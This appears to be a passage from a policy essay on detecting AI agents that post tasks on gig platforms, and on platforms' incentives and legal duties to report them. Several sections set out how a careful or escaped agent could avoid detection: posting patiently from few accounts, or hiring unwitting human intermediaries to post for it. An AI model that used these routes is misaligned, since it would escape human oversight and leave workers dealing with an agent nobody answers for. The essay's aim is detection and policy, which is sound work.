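A single link is also weak evidence. A site with 100,000 accounts has about five billion pairs of accounts. If one pair in a million shares a trace by coincidence, the platform will see 5,000 false links, compared with about four true ones from the agent with 30 accounts and a q of 1%. The team needs links that are rare or that come in groups.

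Identity checks make the trade-off worse for the agent, because it must pass 30 of them and a household only one. At the prices requesters offered on RentAHuman, 30 simple accounts would cost about $450 and 30 verified financial accounts about $4,500. Paying 300 workers the median price of $25 would cost $7,500 a month, so the simple accounts would add 6% to the first month's wages and the verified ones 60%. Gig accounts may cost more or less than either type, and the agent could keep using them in later months, but the checks would still burden it far more than a household.

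### When the trade-off fails

The trade-off applies only to agents that want many hires quickly. An agent that needs one person to pass one identity check can post once from one account, leaving no regular schedule to detect and no second account to link.

A patient agent can also avoid it. At ten hires a month, a single account can reach 300 hires in two and a half years. Three accounts can reach that total in ten months, and the platform would have only three pairs of accounts to compare. Delay may be a serious problem for an agent with a deadline or a monthly bill for computing power, but other agents may be able to wait.

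High volume isn't suspicious in itself. A marketing agency may post 300 tasks a month from one account, and a sensible platform will approve that after checking the business. An AI agent working through a registered company could get the same approval. The company's registration would name at least one person, which would help with accountability if the name is real.

### When a person does the posting

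The agent can also pay someone to post for it. For example, an agent could hire a freelancer as its assistant and ask her to find a photographer. She would log in to her own account, write the task, pay with her own card and answer the applicants. She may think her employer is a busy executive.

When a person writes the task herself, every signal will correctly indicate a human requester, because by the definition used here the posting isn't agent-originated. If she pasted in text from an agent, the posting arguably would be agent-originated, but to the platform it would look the same as an advert a person wrote with a chatbot. A better detector wouldn't help in either case.

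The platform can hold someone responsible for the posting, which may be all an unpaid photographer needs, but it has nobody who answers for the agent. A team that wants early warning of unaccountable agents could therefore have complete and accurate records and still miss this one.

Detection might still work one step earlier, when the agent recruits its human intermediary. Requesters on RentAHuman have already advertised for people to open accounts and to stand in for somebody else, and those postings were easy to recognise. Such a posting may be a gig platform's only chance to detect the agent, and the platform has no chance if the agent finds its first intermediary by email.

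Intermediaries cost the agent money, make mistakes, and may ask for a video call or go to the police. But the North Korean workers found strangers willing to lend their names and homes, so an agent with money could probably do the same.

### Will detection lose?

Some researchers expect detection to get steadily harder. Sadasivan and colleagues, cited in *ARB*, argue that reliable detection of AI text is difficult under realistic attacks. Fayolle and colleagues call bot detection a cat-and-mouse game. They note that web agents are still expensive to run, which limits large-scale use to well-funded operators, but they expect this to change as agents become cheaper and more capable. Defenders also have to retrain their detectors for every new agent, while an agent needs only one disguise that works.

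Part of the case for detection is that an agent has to disguise its whole session. Kang and colleagues argue that faking only some parts will leave inconsistencies between them, and the failed stealth modes support this. Fayolle and colleagues also expect websites to rely more on cryptographic proof of what a visitor is, which would reduce their need to guess from its behaviour.

Physical tasks that an agent posts on a gig platform also leave traces outside the posting itself. Somebody has to be paid, a parcel has to go to an address, and a worker meets people and remembers what they asked for. Better language models don't remove these traces, though they may make an agent better at choosing which ones to leave.

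The pessimists are probably right that wording and posting times won't remain reliable signals as agents adapt. They may soon be right about browser sessions too, since the published detectors did badly against one purpose-built agent. The argument about money and physical tasks is sound, but these traces show only that someone paid or received a parcel, not that an AI was involved. A team can use them to find an accountable person, or to discover that the person on record has never heard of the task, but not to establish that a cooperative, well-paid front man is working for an AI agent.

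### What no detections would show

If a platform runs its tests for a month, investigates every flag and finds no unaccountable agent, that result is more reassuring about some kinds of agent than others.

Suppose the team initially thought there was a 10% chance that a careless unaccountable agent was using the site and, separately, a 10% chance that a careful one was. The tests had a 95% chance of catching the careless agent and a 2% chance of catching the careful one. After a month without detections, Bayes' rule lowers the first probability from 10% to about 0.6%. The second falls only to 9.8%, so the team has learned almost nothing about whether a careful agent was using the site.

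When a test finds no postings by AI agents, the number it could have missed depends on how often it catches them. If it has a 50% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, there were probably no more than four (with 95% confidence). If the chance is 1%, there could have been almost 300. Both limits could be higher in practice, because an agent that fools the test once will probably fool it every time, so the chances aren't independent.

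Platforms can already detect careless agents. RentAHuman's five busiest software accounts typically posted again within two minutes, and one program told workers to send their results to an address that only led back to the workers' own computers. An agent whose owner has abandoned it is likely to be careless too, because nobody set it up to hide and it has no particular reason to start. A platform that checks whether requesters can name the person or organization they act for should find many abandoned agents, unless their software happens to hide them well. Finding none would therefore be decent evidence that they are rare on the site.

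An agent that had escaped human control and understood how platforms look for it might evade these signals. No such agent has been confirmed on any gig platform. If one were capable and careful enough, platform records would look the same as they do now, so they can't show whether it exists. That would take other evidence, such as tests of whether current models can survive without human help.

Trends in detections are hard to interpret for the same reason. If detections fall from 50 a month to five, agents may have left the site or learned to avoid the tests. A platform can partly distinguish the two by posting tasks with its own agents every month, including some that try to pass as people. If the tests still catch those agents, fewer outside agents are probably using the site. If the tests have started to miss them, outside agents may still be there undetected.

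## Whether platforms have reason to look and to report

Test agents, confirmation messages and investigators all cost money, and each platform decides whether to spend it. Fraud detection largely pays for itself because fraud costs the platform money. But an abandoned agent that pays its workers and asks for nothing harmful brings in revenue, so the platform has little financial reason to look for it.

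### What a platform earns from a task

Freelance platforms mostly charge a percentage of the price. Upwork charges both the worker and the client, according to its *Annual Shareholder Report 2025*. Its revenue in 2025 was $787.8 million on $4.0 billion of transactions, or about 20%. The ratio was similar in the second quarter of 2026, when Upwork (2026) reported revenue of $191.7 million on $966.4 million of transactions. Revenue also includes advertising and memberships, so 20% is a rough guide to the fee on one task. Braintrust, another freelance marketplace, charges the client 15% on top of the agreed price under its terms.

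Upwork can earn money even from a job that nobody is hired for, because freelancers spend tokens called Connects to apply and can buy more. An agent that posts jobs and never hires anyone may therefore bring Upwork revenue at freelancers' expense.

Agents also offer growth to a company that needs it. Upwork had 763,000 active clients in June, 4% fewer than a year earlier. In the company's third-quarter remarks, chief executive Hayden Brown called agent connections "an important new source of demand" and said the value of work started through them had grown by more than 150% in October alone (Upwork, 2026). She didn't give the starting figure, which may have been tiny. On the same day, the company opened a public test of Upwork Now, which connects agents and clients with freelancers who are online and ready to start. A platform selling that service won't want to question every agent that connects.

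RentAHuman's position is more unusual. On its home page, the company invites visitors to "Give your AI a body", yet only about 9% of the listings in YeckehZaare's audit had an agent label. The company would probably be glad to find more agents among its customers, as long as someone controls them. It also advises requesters on that page to check a worker's verification before choosing one, but it gives workers no similar advice about requesters.

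### The cost of checking a $25 task

Suppose a reviewer costs $30 an hour, including overheads, and needs ten minutes to check a posting. Both figures are guesses. Upwork's median time to review a user report in 2025 was 22 minutes, according to Upwork (2026), but that probably includes time in the queue.

| | One $25 task | An average Upwork client over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $25 | $5,418 |
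| Platform's revenue at 20% | $5 | $1,084 |
| One ten-minute check | $5 | $5 |
| Check as a share of revenue | 100% | 0.5% |

Checking every small task would use up the whole fee, while checking each regular requester once a year would cost very little. This is a good reason to verify requesters rather than postings, at least on sites where requesters come back.

On the invented site from earlier, reviewing all of the roughly 54,500 postings that one test flagged would cost $272,500 a month, or about $15,000 for each of the 18 that came from unaccountable agents. If the platform first asked requesters to confirm their tasks and reviewed only the 1,100 that remained, the cost would fall to $5,500, or about $300 each. A serious investigation would take longer than the ten minutes assumed here, but the confirmation message would still remove most of the cost.

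If the message annoyed one in 50 of the flagged requesters into canceling a $25 task, the platform would also lose about $5,450 in fees, nearly as much as it spent on reviewers.

The 18 postings by unaccountable agents bring in $90 a month in fees, so blocking them would cost the platform almost nothing. Leaving them alone would also cost it almost nothing, unless one of them caused trouble. The early warning mostly benefits people outside the company, which is the main reason to doubt that platforms will look for unaccountable agents without outside pressure.

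### Chargebacks, workers and payment partners

Platforms have better reasons to look for agents with inattentive owners. If a cardholder doesn't recognise a charge from an agent she forgot about, she may ask her bank to reverse it. By then the platform may have paid the worker, and it may have to bear the loss. One reversed $25 payment costs as much as the platform earns in fees from five good tasks.

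Upwork set aside $2.5 million for transaction losses in the second quarter, up from $1.8 million a year earlier. That is about 0.26% of the money that passed through the site. A detector that prevented every such loss would save around $10 million a year, but agents probably cause a small part of the total. The saving would justify some extra work on payment checks, but not a large programme to find agents.

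Payment partners can put more pressure on platforms than the losses themselves do. Card networks can penalise merchants with too many disputed payments, and losing the ability to take cards would be a serious problem for a marketplace. Upwork's annual report lists the loss of its banking and payment partners among its main risks. RentAHuman also depends on ordinary cards and bank transfers, according to a lawyer's commentary in JURIST. When the lawyer tried to register from Iran, RentAHuman told him its tasks weren't available in his country. The platform can evidently screen people when it thinks payments or sanctions require it.

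Workers' trust matters too, though its value is harder to measure. In the RentAHuman study, one author applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar also found a "certified" badge on several of the problematic tasks. Workers who have a few such experiences will stop applying, and then honest requesters will leave too.

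Upwork acted on this kind of complaint in 2025 by introducing a policy against "ghost jobs", which clients post without meaning to hire. Upwork warns and then blocks clients who keep closing jobs without hiring, and it returns freelancers' Connects if the blocked client still has open jobs. The rule would catch some badly run agents without Upwork having to identify them as agents.

Blocking the wrong people can be expensive. In 2025 Upwork received 110,487 appeals against suspensions and approved 32,980, or 30%. It received nearly five times as many appeals as the year before, though it had also made appealing easier. Ukrainian freelancers complained of a wave of blocks, with more than 100 known cases, according to dev.ua. Some of the accounts had earned $300,000, which at a 20% rate would have brought Upwork about $60,000 each. A former Upwork community manager who was helping the freelancers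 said the platform would begin unblocking them. His advice for people working near electronic warfare suggests that strange location data was part of the problem, but the cause isn't clear.

### Meta and its scam advertisers

The best evidence of how a platform acts when detection threatens its revenue comes from advertising. Reuters obtained internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and reported on them in 2025 stories that appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta projected late in 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods.

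Meta's systems had flagged much of the fraud, but the company banned an advertiser only if the systems calculated at least a 95% chance that it was committing fraud. Below that threshold, Meta charged suspected advertisers more to win ad auctions, which it called a "penalty bid". In the first half of 2025, according to one document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers couldn't take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million.

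Meta seems to have weighed its revenue from scam advertisements against the fines it might face. In one document, it put the revenue from those with higher legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months, and in another it anticipated fines of up to $1 billion. A year of that revenue was therefore about seven times the largest fine it expected.

Meta disputes much of this. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said that 0.15% was not a hard limit. He also said that penalty bids had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced revenue, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

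Meta showed that it could reduce banned advertising from China, and then let much of it return. A special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from banned advertisements from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, which Stone said was always meant to be temporary, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to 16%.

If agents become a large part of their business, I expect gig platforms to have a weaker form of the same incentive. The parallel is weak for unaccountable agents in particular, because far less than $16 billion is at stake, and perhaps no revenue at all. An agent's posting also isn't a scam, so a platform can't treat every agent as a suspect. Meta's 95% threshold isn't comparable with Upwork's, because Meta's is the estimated probability that one advertiser is a fraudster, not the accuracy of a model.

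A gig platform might charge suspected agents a higher fee, or penalty bid, instead of finding out who is responsible for them. That would discourage some agents, but it would also make the remaining suspects more profitable than ordinary customers.

### North Korean workers

Platforms have more reason to look when paying the wrong person is illegal. A UN panel found that North Korean IT workers were using Upwork under false nationalities in 2021 and 2022, according to NK News (*North Korean IT workers sell their skills on freelance platform Upwork*). The US Treasury has said that such schemes earned nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

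In July, several governments issued another warning. The Japanese Ministry of Finance's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) asks platforms to check identity documents strictly, require in-person interviews and build systems that detect suspicious account details. It lists nine warning signs for platforms, such as an account holder whose name doesn't match the payment account. It also warns that paying North Korean IT workers may break the law in Japan, the United States, South Korea and elsewhere.

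It is hard to tell how much the platforms have done in response. Upwork increased the number of identity-verified freelancers by 22% in 2025 and says that proposals from "bad-actor" freelancers fell by 82%. The company doesn't say how many of those freelancers were North Korean, and the expanded identity checks were optional.

Platforms have almost none of the reasons to act on AI agents that they had to act on North Korean workers. In the North Korean case, governments named the group, explained why it was dangerous, published warning signs and threatened penalties. Nobody has done this for unaccountable agents, and paying a worker on an agent's behalf isn't illegal in itself. The North Koreans were also mostly workers, so checks designed to catch them screen workers rather than the requesters who post tasks. This difference may be shrinking. Security Alliance, a group that tracks threats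 to cryptocurrency firms, has found North Korean operators posing as recruiters on sites including Upwork, Freelancer and Fiverr.

### Is it safer not to know?

A nervous lawyer might advise a platform not to look, since knowledge can create liability. For agent-originated postings this worry is mostly exaggerated.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a hosting service from liability for users' illegal content as long as it doesn't know about the content, or removes it quickly once it does. A service doesn't lose this protection merely because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith. A platform that learns an AI wrote a request for a plumber hasn't learned of anything illegal.

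In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents most civil claims that treat a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and courts have generally applied it even when the platform knew about the content. It also protects good-faith removals. It doesn't protect platforms from federal criminal law, and it is less clear whether it applies when the platform's own AI assistant wrote the offending text.

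The better argument for not investigating concerns unpaid workers. The JURIST commentary suggests that an agent's contract with a worker must belong to the agent's developer, the account's owner or the platform. If a platform investigates and finds that the first two don't exist, it has shown that it is the only party left to sue. A platform might stop investigating to avoid this, but it would be more sensible to make sure that the money is in escrow before work starts.

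### Does any law require a report?

No law in the table requires a gig platform to report a posting merely because it came from an AI agent or because nobody is accountable for the agent.

| Law | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | Is an agent-originated posting enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Hosting services, including gig platforms | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | No |
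| EU Digital Services Act, Article 30 | Platforms where consumers buy from traders, except small firms | A trader offering goods or services to consumers | No |
| US Section 230 | Nobody has to report | Nothing, as it only limits liability | No |
| US suspicious-activity rules | Banks, money transmitters and some other financial firms | Suspicious transactions, usually above a minimum amount | No |
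| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The AI system's provider | An AI system meant to interact directly with people | Perhaps, but the duty is to inform the person, not to report |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, meaning the most heavily trained ones | A "critical safety incident" | No |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Platforms that organise people's work | The work relationship and the platform's own automated management | No |

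**Threats to life.** Article 18 comes closest to requiring platforms to report dangerous tasks. A platform that suspects a crime threatening someone's life must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities. But the JURIST commentary describes how an agent could ask one worker when a woman leaves her office, another to photograph the address she visits in the afternoon, and a third to note which car is parked outside her home. Each request looks harmless, and the platform would become suspicious only if it connected the three. The law doesn't impose a general duty to monitor, so a platform that never links its accounts may never form a suspicion it has to report.

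Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to collect a trader's name, contact details, identification and payment account. On most gig sites the trader is the worker selling a service, so the rule usually won't identify the owner of an AI agent that posts a task.

In the United States, the threshold for a suspicious-activity report is generally $5,000 for banks and $2,000 for money transmitters. One ground for suspicion is that a transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation. The €9 paid to the man who walked in circles in Porto might have been suspicious on that ground, but it was far below either threshold. An agent that spent $7,500 on 300 hires could exceed either threshold if a payment firm connected the payments and found them suspicious. The federal reporting rules may not cover the platform itself. Upwork has a subsidiary licensed in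 California as an internet escrow agent, but an escrow licence doesn't by itself make a company subject to those rules.

**Disclosure to workers.** Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The provider is normally the company that developed the system, not the gig platform or the agent's owner. Messages to an applicant look like an interaction, but it is less clear that a posting counts as one. Most listings on RentAHuman have a "human" label, so a provider would have a weak argument that the site's name should lead workers to expect an AI. Open-source systems aren't exempt from this article, but it may be hard to enforce against volunteer developers, and harder still against an agent that somebody has modified.

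California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to what a team wanting early warning would need. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. Loss of control over a frontier model, or theft of its weights (the files that make up a trained model), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other two categories are harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases that risk. If an escaped agent paid someone $25 to collect a parcel, the platform's evidence would probably not show a critical safety incident. The platform could still send a report, but it has no duty to, and the office might have no reason to act on it.

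EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive deals with employment status and with the systems that platforms use to monitor and manage workers. It gives people rights to information and human review if the platform's software assigns them tasks or rates them. An outside client's agent isn't normally the platform's system, even if the worker feels managed by it in the same way.

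### Who could use a report

No recipient is designated for these reports, so the best one depends on the problem. A platform should report a threat against someone to the police and a stolen card to the payment firm. If the platform can tell which company's agent was involved, perhaps from signed traffic, that company is probably the most useful recipient, because it may be able to identify the customer, check the agent's records and shut the agent down. If the company's investigation showed that a critical safety incident had occurred, SB 53 could then require the company to report it.

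The company also has an interest in deciding that nothing serious happened. A public body with technical staff, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would be a useful second recipient for reports, but gig platforms have no duty to report to it. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, but it is a poor place to send messages and payment details.

### Labels and protected reporting

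Mandatory labels would help workers most. Mehta and Deshkumar want accurate labels, a visible access channel, warnings about risky kinds of task, and escrow locks that stop a requester from collecting the work during the application stage and then cancelling. A legal duty to label would give honest companies a common standard and make it easier to punish companies that lie. It wouldn't do anything about an agent with no principal, because there would be nobody to punish.

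Protected reporting would reduce the legal risk of making a report. US financial firms that file suspicious-activity reports have legal protection from their customers' claims, and SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who raise concerns. A trust-and-safety worker at a gig platform would normally have neither protection. US law also restricts when a service may disclose the contents of private messages. It makes an exception for emergencies involving death or serious injury, but a strange request for a parcel would hardly qualify.

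Lawmakers could protect platforms that report in good faith to a named body and share only the records needed to investigate. I think this would do more than a duty to report, at least at first. If platforms must report whatever they discover but have no duty to look, they have a reason not to look.

### Sharing signals between platforms

An agent that one platform suspends can open an account on another. Child-safety teams face a similar problem, so they share digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which let a platform recognise an image the first time someone uploads it there. Under Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act, US banks that notify the Treasury can exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, with protection from liability.

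The banking scheme is the better model because deciding whether a requester is suspicious takes judgment, and the traces that platforms might share, such as wallets, callback addresses and payment references, can belong to innocent people. Identifying a known abuse image requires less judgment, since the image is illegal wherever it appears and its fingerprint either matches or doesn't.

Privacy is the strongest objection to sharing. If the invented site shared all 1,100 flagged postings before anyone had confirmed them, it would warn other companies about more than 1,000 postings by people or accountable agents. Replacing phone numbers with scrambled codes would give little protection, because a computer can scramble every possible number and look for a match. A safer scheme would share a trace only after a person had investigated, delete it after a fixed time, and let the account holder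 see and challenge it. It would also forbid members from suspending anyone because of a shared trace alone.

Competition lawyers would worry about rivals exchanging information on customers and jointly refusing to serve them. Platforms with their own AI tools also have a reason to call other companies' agents suspicious. An independent operator could reduce the legal risk by keeping prices and volumes out of the system and admitting small platforms on equal terms, but each member would still have to decide for itself which customers to serve. Even so, I wouldn't start with this proposal, because until somebody confirms a few cases, the platforms would mostly be sharing mistaken reports.

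### Published counts and access for researchers

Counting the job posts that come from AI agents would cost less than the other proposals and make them easier to judge. Upwork's transparency report includes counts of scams, appeals and user reports, but not of job posts from AI agents. The company must know how many came through its official connection, since it told investors how fast that business was growing.

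A useful set of counts would include:

- postings by access channel, and the number of separate requesters behind them
- suspected undeclared agents, and how many named a principal when asked
- cases that were still unexplained after an investigation
- the share of the platform's own test agents that its detectors caught

Without the last count, the platform that looks hardest will appear to have the worst problem. Ten unexplained cases at a platform that catches 80% of its test agents are less worrying than none at a platform that catches 2%. If platforms publish only annual totals, without the rules or thresholds behind them, the figures should do little to help agents evade detection or to reveal business secrets, which are two objections platforms may raise.

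Outside researchers could check these counts. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data, but only from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and most gig platforms are far smaller. The RentAHuman studies relied almost entirely on listings that the company happened to leave public and could close at any time. Researchers don't need names or private messages for most of this work. They could send their own detectors to run on the platform's servers and receive only the error rates.

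### The least a report should contain

SB 53 asks for very little in a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. Someone investigating an unaccountable agent would need more:

1. **The posting.** Its full text, time, access channel and the label that workers saw.
2. **The evidence for an AI agent.** Each signal separately, with its false positive rate if the platform knows it, so that the reader can judge whether four signals are really one.
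3. **The evidence about a principal.** Which identity checks the account passed, where the payment trail stopped, and what happened when the platform asked who was responsible.
4. **What happened next.** Whether anyone did the work, what they handed over, how much money moved and whether anybody is in danger.
5. **Linked accounts.** How many there are and which traces connect them.
6. **The best innocent explanation.** For example, an agency may have failed to answer its email.
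7. **Records and a contact.** What the platform has saved, how long it will keep it, and a person who can answer questions.

The first version of a report can leave out the names of workers and account holders, but it needs enough detail to give an investigator somewhere to start. For example, it could state that an account using a prepaid card posted three requests for identity checks through the API, that nobody answered two messages, and that one worker has already handed over a verified account. A report that an agent may be using the site, with no further detail, would be useless to any recipient.
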